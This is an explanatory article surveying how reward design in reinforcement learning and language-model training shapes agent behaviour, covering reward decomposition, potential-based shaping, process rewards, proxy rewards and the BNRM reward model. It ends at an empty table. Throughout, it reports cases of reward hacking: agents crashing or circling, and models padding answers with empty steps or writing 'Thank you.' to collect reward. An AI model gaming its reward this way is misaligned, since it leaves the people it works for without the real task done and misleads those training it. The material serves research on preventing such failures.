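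This argument leaves out accuracy lost before training. If an increase in any past exposure may only raise the risk score, the model can't use trends freely. A borrower whose balance went from 30 to 60 to 90 can never score as riskier than one whose balance was 90 throughout, even if rising debt is the stronger warning sign. Tan acknowledges that lenders use trends like this and that excluding them loses predictive value, but doesn't measure how much. Constrained malware detectors lose more accuracy than these credit models partly for a similar reason, since they can't count any feature as evidence that a file is harmless.

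### Larger models

These results come from small networks. The largest monotonic network in the benchmark tables has 42,000 parameters, and the largest dataset has nearly half a million loans. Large language models have billions of parameters, and most of their internal features have no direction that a builder could know in advance. Small drawbacks may also grow with depth. Even in the design that Sartor and colleagues recommend, the average gradient at the start of training grew more than a hundredfold between 4 and 10 layers. Cooper and colleagues measured a loss in summarization when they constrained part of a language model, but that model was also small. To find out how the performance gap between constrained and unconstrained networks changes with scale, researchers would have to train both kinds at several sizes with the same data and computing power.

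## Reward terms with a fixed sign

Builders can also put sign constraints on an agent's reward, often by writing it as a sum of named terms and giving each term a fixed sign. A simulated moon lander, for example, may gain points for landing safely and lose points for crashing or burning fuel. Researchers call this reward decomposition, and it lets people inspect each term separately. The fixed signs make the reward easy to read, but they also affect how long the agent keeps going, sometimes in ways the builder didn't intend.

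### Explaining a choice by its terms

Many agents choose actions by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent expects from that action and everything after it, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

A single Q-value doesn't show why one action beats another. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore trained agents to estimate a separate Q-value for each term. These add up to the overall Q-value, so subtracting them term by term explains a choice between two actions. Suppose a lander fires its main engine instead of doing nothing, and the differences are as follows:

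| Term | Advantage of firing the engine |
|---|---|
| Crashing | +8 |
| Speed | +5 |
| Tilt | +2 |
| Distance to the landing pad | −1 |
| Fuel | −9 |

Firing wins by 5 points. To shorten the explanation, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages total 10 points, so crashing (8) and speed (5) are enough together. They then look for the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both of these advantages necessary. Fuel is enough by itself, because its 9 points outweigh either advantage alone. The short explanation is that firing the engine lowers the risk of a crash and slows the lander, which together outweigh the fuel used.

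The explanation is accurate only if the estimates are. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), estimates each term's Q-value as if the agent would afterwards act only to maximize that term. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, while the estimates for every other move included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, because each term's estimate assumed a different plan. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the highest total Q-value and update every term's estimate for that same action. They prove that this finds the best policy and the correct Q-value for each term, provided the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action often enough.

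Separate Q-values can reveal mistakes that a single total hides. The moon lander's rewards included shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide an agent while it learns, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. Even just above the pad, these terms almost entirely determined the agent's choices, and the terms for landing and crashing hardly mattered. In another agent, some terms that could only be penalties had large positive Q-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which produced small positive errors early on and amplified them. A fixed sign makes such errors easy to detect, because a sum of penalties can't be positive.

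### Whether the explanations help people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested such explanations on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which of four objects it would attack. They then saw its choice. One group also saw a bar chart of the Q-values for six reward terms, one saw maps of what the agent's estimates depended on, one saw both, and one saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

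People who saw both the bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. It did so because the training method estimated Q-values for a policy that sometimes attacked at random.

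The explanations didn't reliably help people predict what the agent would do. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation and didn't improve over time. At three decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, while those without explanations relied on simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

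Participants in later studies answered an easier question. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people scenes from a driving game (127 participants) or Pacman (159 participants) and asked which of two reward terms the agent prioritized. Bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw randomly chosen scenes were right 18% of the time without bars and 44% with them. The bars had little effect on people's confidence or satisfaction. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes two more studies in which people compared reward terms.

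Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favored the bars, which display almost exactly what participants were asked about. They also trained their agents with HRA. An HRA agent acts on the sum of its estimates, so the bars show what led to each choice, but they may not show the rewards the agent will receive. Together, these studies suggest that reward decomposition helps people understand an agent's priorities more than it helps them predict its actions.

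Decomposing a reward function into its terms takes less work than it used to. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the function's code, identifies the terms and rewrites the code to return each one separately.

### Rewards that lengthen or shorten a run

Suppose an agent receives the same reward c at every step until its run ends. If it can continue for n more steps, it can expect a further

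c + γc + γ²c + … + γⁿ⁻¹c

This sum has the same sign as c. The agent does best to keep the run going if c is positive and to end it if c is negative. The size of c matters only when other terms are involved.

A positive reward per step can make an agent put off finishing its task. With a reward of c = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A bonus for finishing must therefore exceed 100, or the agent does better by never finishing.

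A negative reward per step can make failure attractive. Suppose a lander loses 1 point per step and 100 points for crashing, and hasn't yet learned to land. Ignoring discounting, it loses 150 points if it hovers until a time limit 150 steps away, so it scores higher by crashing immediately.

In the moon lander experiment, the agent trained with HRA similarly learned to crash, either by toppling over or by flying out of the frame. Its Q-values were higher for doing nothing than for firing the main engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute this to HRA optimizing each term separately. Agents trained with two other methods learned to land safely under the same rewards. The penalties gave agents a reason to end the run early, but an agent with accurate estimates still did better by landing safely.

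Adding 1 to every step's reward rewards an agent for playing longer if it can influence how long the game lasts. Builders can easily overlook this effect because it disappears when all runs have the same length. If every game lasts 100 steps, for example, the change raises every undiscounted total by 100 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Rewards an agent can collect repeatedly

A reward term that is never negative can also make an agent go in circles. Suppose the agent can return to its starting point after n steps, and the term gives r₁, r₂, …, rₙ along the way. Since none of these is negative, their sum L is positive if at least one is positive. Without discounting, m laps give m × L, which grows without limit as m increases. Unless other terms subtract at least L per lap, enough laps will earn more than any finite reward for completing the task.

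In Randløv and Alstrøm's example, an agent learns to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. If it earns 1 point for each meter it moves closer and nothing for moving away, it gains 5 points per lap by riding in a small circle that takes it five meters closer and then five meters away. Riding straight to a goal 100 meters away earns 100 points, so the circling agent has earned more after 21 laps.

Discounting limits the total reward but may not solve the problem. If each meter takes one step and γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 51 points, while riding straight to a goal 50 meters away is worth about 39. Without a bonus for arriving, the agent still does better by circling.

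The solution is to subtract points for moving away. Potential-based shaping, a method due to Ng, Harada and Russell, does this systematically. The builder assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the shaping reward for each move is the change in potential. For a loop through states A, B and C, the rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

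Around a loop of states, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the rewards sum to zero. If any reward on the loop is positive, another must be negative. Requiring that a progress reward never be negative therefore rules out the cancellation that stops an agent from gaining reward by going in circles.

With discounting, the shaping reward becomes γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over a run of n steps, everything cancels except

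γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the builder sets the potential of every final state to zero, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(first state), which is the same whatever the agent does. In a run that never ends, the discount γⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches the same value as long as the potentials are bounded. The shaping rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

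### Language models that add empty steps

Language models can have the same problem when they receive a process reward, which scores each intermediate step rather than the final result. In math problems, a process reward model typically gives each line of working a score between 0 and 1. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the usual training objective as the expected sum of these scores. A language model's text keeps growing, so the model can't return to an earlier state, but it can always add another step. If no score is negative, adding a step never lowers the sum.

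In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems. The reward was the sum of process rewards plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to write more and more short steps, some of which contained only a single word or an emoji. In one answer, steps such as "Step nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total reward reached 146. A correct answer was worth 5 points, the same as 25 empty steps that scored 0.2 each.

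The labels used to train the process reward model may explain why empty steps scored above zero. Gao and colleagues had another model complete each partial solution eight times and labeled a step correct if at least one completion reached the correct answer. An empty step hardly affects whether a completion can reach that answer, so one that follows sound reasoning would usually be labeled correct.

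Gao and colleagues tried dividing the total reward by the number of steps, but repeating an answer's last sentence enough times could still raise its score above the original's. A penalty for each step had the same weakness.

They then proposed two other rules. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

No step can now earn a positive reward, and only steps below the threshold lose points. Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. With η = 0.5, a five-step answer might look like this:

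| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

If the model adds an empty step that scores 0.2, the plain sum rises to 3.5, the Clip total falls to −0.5, and the Delta total stays at 0.9.

Under Delta, the mistake after step 2 doesn't increase that step's credit, because training credits each step with all the rewards from that step onward. For step 2, these add up to 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.8, which is its own score. The later scores cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, so padding the end of an answer can't increase the credit for earlier steps. Unlike potential-based shaping, Delta can change which policy is best, because the total reward equals the score of the first step, and the model chooses that step.

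Gao and colleagues tested these rules on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first column of results gives accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next word, and the second when it picks words at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely words | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
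| Plus summed process rewards | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The third row shows the model after one pass through the training data because its performance declined after that. Clip and Delta prevented this decline but improved little on the correct-answer reward alone. Across six models, adding both changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when the model output the most likely word at each step. With random sampling, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

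### Answers with one step or none

Clip reverses the original incentive to add steps, because a process reward that is never positive favors stopping early. An answer with no steps receives no penalty, so only the reward for a correct answer favors working through the problem.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by its worst step, using the minimum of the process rewards instead of their sum. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding an answer doesn't increase its reward. However, the method produced answers that were too short.

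In practice, the method uses a smooth version of the minimum, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, and the lowest score gets nearly all of the weight. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the result is about 0.202, whereas the plain sum is 1.9.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with each rule. With the plain sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to faulty attempts to carry it out, so the math model learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average accuracy on five math tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, a model trained on process rewards alone reached 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% for one trained only on whether its final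 answers were correct. The models that used process rewards with the minimum needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

A combination of the minimum and correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems did best, with 53.3%. But 4.5 of its 5 points over the model trained only on correct answers came from one test, AMC23, where it answered nine more of the 40 questions correctly.

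Some models trained with the minimum wrote their entire answer as one long step. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the baseline, an amount that training subtracts from the reward to judge whether an answer is better than other answers to the same question. One version of the baseline subtracted the other answers' average reward per step once for every step in the answer. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total process reward of 0.6, an answer with two steps ends up at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and one with ten steps at 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The model could avoid most of the subtraction by putting everything into one step, but then the steps of its reasoning could not be scored separately. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps solved this problem.

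Other models stopped solving the problems and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This eventually happened in every run that used only process rewards, and in the main experiment it began around update 270. Cheng and colleagues blame the process reward model, which scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." isn't a mistake in itself, and its score can't depend on whether a solution follows. The minimum may make this worse, since any further step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in their main experiment.

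Checking final answers has weaknesses too. Another run combined both kinds of reward but doubled the process rewards. The model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Penalties that a floor erases

Some builders prevent the total reward from falling below zero, even when individual terms are negative. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this for a single competition problem whose answer is 117. A correct answer earns 1 point. Otherwise, the model earns partial credit for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The near miss 118 earns 0.6, the same as all five milestones together. An incorrect answer that goes in circles loses 0.3, and one that doesn't put its final result in a marked box loses 0.5. With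 both faults, the reward is

max(0, base − 0.3 − 0.5)

where the base is the credit before penalties. Since the partial credit never exceeds 0.6, an incorrect answer with both faults always gets zero. The table shows the other cases.

| Milestones reached | No faults | Goes in circles | No box | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First three | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First four | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
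| All five | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The penalties have the least effect on the worst answers because the reward has a floor of zero. If an answer reaches no milestones, going in circles or leaving out the box doesn't lower its reward. If it reaches four milestones but leaves out the box, going in circles doesn't lower its reward any further. The floor also removes the reward for progress, since an answer without a box earns zero whether it reaches four milestones or none. Without the floor, the answer with four milestones would get −0.15 and the one with none would get −0.5, so training could still favor the better one.

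The experiment succeeded with the floor in place. A 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a reward only for the correct answer, and 92.2% after training with the detailed reward. But partial credit can hide failure. Clay and colleagues trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, then trained it with the detailed reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

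### Process rewards in current training

Many developers avoid the problem of summing step rewards by giving one reward for the whole answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now widely used to train models on math. It has the model write several answers to the same question and converts each answer's reward R into

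(R − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers get rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the results are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of −1, −1, 0 and 0 give the same results, so the sign of the whole-answer reward has no effect, and only the differences between answers' rewards matter. A floor at zero can still do harm by erasing those differences. If it sets all four rewards to zero, the model learns nothing from them.

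Liu and colleagues find that process rewards have a less clear advantage in training than in choosing among a finished model's answers. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its account of training R1, as Cheng and colleagues note. Developers who use process rewards often combine them with a check of the final result. For example, Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, adds the process reward only if the code works. PAPO, a method for math, uses process rewards only to compare correct answers. VPPO finds the first mistake in an answer, rewards the steps before it and penalizes only what follows.

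Under a rule like Posterior-GRPO's, a model gets no process reward for an empty or wrong answer. But if the process reward is a sum of nonnegative step scores, the model can still raise it by padding a correct answer. To prevent that, builders also need to limit the total, as Delta does, or score the reasoning as a whole.

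## Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that maximizing a reward that rises only with things people value can still do harm if the reward omits something else they value.

The model describes the world by several attributes, and a person's utility U strictly increases with each of them. A shared resource limits how high the attributes can go together. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also strictly increases with every attribute, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. An AI agent changes the state to maximize a proxy, which strictly increases with some attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

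### A website with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a site that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. In a simplified version, each of these four attributes is at least 0, their squares can total at most 100, and true utility is the sum of the attributes. All four start at 4. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure.

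| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Resource used up | 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Resources shifting | 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Resources shifting | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 64 at the start, so the agent can first raise revenue and engagement without lowering anything. This brings utility close to its maximum of 20, reached when all four attributes are at 5. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. Lowering both from 4 to 2 adds 1.9 to the proxy and removes 4 points from their total. Lowering both from 1 to 0 adds only about 0.1 to the proxy and removes 2 points. The proxy rises in every row, so designers who watch only the proxy would see steady progress.

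### Why the omitted attributes end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose diversity were still above its minimum in the final state. The agent could lower diversity slightly and use the freed resource to raise revenue slightly. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy value, since the proxy rises with revenue and doesn't depend on diversity. But by assumption the agent eventually maximizes the proxy, so the earlier state can't have been final.

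The harm may still be small. In the example, utility ends less than 2 points below its starting value because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited harm. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition holds exactly when every proxy that omits attributes can push utility down to any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

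Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, which can both be negative but can't add up to more than 10, and the agent is rewarded only for x. If utility is x + y, the agent can shift resources from y to x forever and utility stays at 10. The condition fails because states with a utility of 10 extend without limit. But suppose each attribute has diminishing returns, with

U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Utility is then about −0.06 when x and y are both 5. It falls to about −32 when x = 15 and y = −5, and to about −1,024 when x = 20 and y = −10.

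Monotonicity doesn't prevent this failure, because the proof that it occurs assumes monotonicity. The agent keeps taking resources from diversity because the proxy keeps rising with revenue. While some of the resource is unused, each new state is at least as high as the last in all four attributes, so no monotonic function of them decreases. Once the resource runs out, each new state is higher in two attributes and lower in the other two, so monotonicity doesn't determine which state is better. A monotonic malware detector can resist an attacker who can't lower the detector's inputs, but this agent can lower diversity and gains by doing so.

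### When two rewards can't be gamed against each other

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how closely a proxy must match the true reward to be safe under any amount of optimization. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one total and lowers the other.

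The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any difference in proxy score is then at least 1 point, which the kitchen can't outweigh.

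But the second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the attic, its proxy and true scores are both 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, its proxy score falls to 0.9 while its true score rises to 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums increase in different directions, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds for policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because these can still vary continuously.

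For a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, every reward rises in one direction, rises in the other or stays constant, so no other kind of proxy is possible.

Correct signs are therefore far from enough to make a reward unhackable, but a hackable reward won't necessarily cause harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find.

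### Rewarding every attribute

If the designers of the website rewarded all four attributes equally, the agent would bring each to 5 and reach the highest possible utility. This assumes that the designers can list every attribute, measure it and weight it roughly correctly. If they gave revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute, the agent would bring revenue to about 9.9 and the others to about 1. Utility would be 12.8, lower than when the designers left out two attributes.

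The list may also grow quickly as an agent gets more tools. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes that a fixed share of an agent's tool pairs each create a new quality to check, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one tool to the next. Going from ten tools to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

Wang and Huang also prove that omitted qualities get less than the ideal amount of effort even if the agent partly shares the designer's goal. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort toward tasks that are easy to measure. But if the website's agent gave equal weight to the proxy and to true utility, utility would still rise from 16 to 19, with diversity and well-being ending at about 3.2 each.

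Even a complete list of rewarded qualities can fail if some are easier to achieve than others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) considers rewarding a language model for both correct and short answers. Suppose no answer can be both. An attempt at a correct answer succeeds 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 points on average, while a short guess always earns 1 point. The paper proves that if a monotonic reward treats the two qualities alike and one can be achieved more reliably, an idealized form of GRPO training ends with the model always choosing that one, even if it starts out mostly trying for the other.

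When Li and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for the sum of correctness and brevity, the model solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. When they gave credit for brevity only to correct answers, this rose to 58%. The second reward is also monotonic but gives correctness priority.

### Updating the proxy

The designers could instead change the proxy as conditions change. Once the website has used up its resource, diversity and well-being are at 4, and revenue and engagement are at 5.8. Raising the lower attributes now takes less of the resource per point, so the designers should reward diversity and well-being. They would have to change the proxy again before the agent pushed these attributes too far above 5.

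Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates of this kind can guarantee improvement. Their proof assumes that the designers remain able to change the reward and know which attributes matter most at the moment, that the agent changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and that the agent wastes nothing. A wasteful agent might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the best guarantee would then come from switching it off immediately.

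Guarantees for repaired rewards can be narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable within a set of only two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. The repaired reward could still rank other policies wrongly.

### Limiting optimization

Stopping the website's agent when it has used up the resource would leave utility at 19.7. One way to stop it is to require it to keep diversity and well-being unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a well-chosen proxy then raises utility by the same amount, but the agent has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

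Another way is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule that kept true reward from declining in every experiment. The rule also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Developers of language models usually penalize a model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove that staying close to a starting policy can guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under that policy's behavior. For example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but it may not when an agent maximizes speed. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. Their theory favors a different measure of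 distance, which compares the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions.

Whether a KL penalty works also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty works if such errors are extremely rare. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies can get unlimited proxy reward while doing no better than the original model.

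Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that highly capable agents tend to cause catastrophe when they maximize a fixed reward for outcomes. In their model, simple or random behavior is safe. Limiting capability to the right degree both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results, but a builder would need to know where to set the limit.

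### Bounded rewards and increasing transformations

If the designers stop rewarding revenue and engagement above 5, the agent can reach both caps without lowering anything, and utility is 18 if it stops there. With caps of 7, reaching both means diversity and well-being can average at most 1, so utility is at most 16. The designers therefore need to know roughly where to set the caps. They also rely on the agent to leave diversity and well-being alone after it reaches the caps, since the reward gives it no reason to protect them.

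Theorem 1 still applies to a reward that levels off but never quite stops rising. If the designers reward the square roots of revenue and engagement, the agent still ends with both at 7.1 and the other two at zero. The theorem also applies to an S-shaped curve such as the one in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which approaches an upper limit of 1. Such curves can help only if something else limits the optimization.

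Applying a strictly increasing function to the total reward does not change the ranking of outcomes. A program that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score will therefore return the same answer, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?*. Such a function cannot correct a reward that gives bad answers the highest scores.

Training is different because it maximizes expected reward. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 0 or 9 with equal probability and so averages 4.5. The first does better, but squaring the scores changes the averages to 25 and 40.5, which puts the second ahead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the only changes to total reward that preserve every such comparison are multiplying it by a positive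 number and adding a constant.

This also limits what a reward model can learn from people's choices. Error-free choices between two outcomes show only which one is better. If people make more mistakes when the outcomes are closer in value, the mistake rate also shows how much better one is.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this freedom to make the reward concave. With a KL penalty of strength γ, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

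π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/γ)

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability and u(y) is the reward. Suppose people prefer one answer to a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, the usual reward makes the second answer about 10 times more likely relative to the first than it was before training. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference, which reduces this factor to 1.01. The model then has little reason to chase tiny improvements that the reward model may have misjudged.

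Transforming each reward before adding them up can even change which answer scores highest. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The usual rewards give both answers the same total. The transformed rewards favor the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, because a very high score on one quality no longer makes up for a low score on the other. Wang and colleagues assume that people judge the two qualities independently and that the builder has chosen a sensible reference answer for each.

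## Reward models built from nonnegative factors

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a new final layer. The language model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a long list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, there are 4,096 of them. The final layer turns this list into a score with a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Both the numbers and the weights can be negative, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

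Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, the chance that people prefer the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With scores of 3 and 1, for example, the chance is 88%. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts both the language model and the final layer to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

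If people tend to pick longer answers, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to predict those choices partly from length. A policy can then get a higher reward by padding its answers. Duan and colleagues designed the Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model (BNRM), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, to reduce this kind of bias.

### A score made of 1,024 parts

BNRM describes each answer by 1,024 factors, θ₁ to θ₁₀₂₄, and multiplies them by 1,024 global weights, which are the same for every answer:

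r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

In these reward models, no factor or weight may be negative. As in nonnegative matrix factorization, this constraint is meant to make each factor represent a recognizable part, such as the step-by-step instructions in an answer.

The model is Bayesian because it treats factors and weights as uncertain. For each factor, the language model outputs a scale λ and a shape k, and training draws a random value

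θ = λ × (−ln(1 − u))^(1/k)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 2 and k = 2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives 1.67 and u = 0.9 gives 3.03. A larger k keeps the values closer together. The scale comes from a ReLU, so it can be exactly zero, which switches the factor off. A penalty also pulls the factors and weights toward a distribution that is densest at zero.

Duan and colleagues want only a few factors to be active in each answer (sparsity), so that different qualities don't blend into one factor. They also want most global weights to be near zero, so that factors reflecting biases such as length have little effect. BNRM differs from a standard reward model in having fixed signs, sparse factors and random draws.

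### How well it ranks answers

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Duan and colleagues started from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model that scores 93.1%, and trained a BNRM layer on top of it. The resulting model scored 93.6%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.7%. Accuracy on safety questions fell by 0.1 points.

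The gains were larger for small models with 2 billion parameters. The table compares RewardBench accuracy for standard training, BNRM and InfoRM, a 2024 method that limits how much information about an answer can affect the score.

| Model and number of training pairs | Standard | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 64.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
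| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 77.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% |

InfoRM achieves most of the same improvement and outperforms BNRM in the last row. BNRM's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also five times the baselines' for these models, and this may explain some of its advantage over standard training.

BNRM helped most when data were scarce or unreliable. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched a standard model trained on 20,000.

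To test for length bias, Duan and colleagues used the hard subset of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 for the standard model to 0.123 for BNRM. But accuracy on these pairs rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BNRM therefore still prefers the longer, worse answer in most of these pairs.

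### Training policies with it

Duan and colleagues then used BNRM to train two language models on 20,000 prompts and tested them on eight tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

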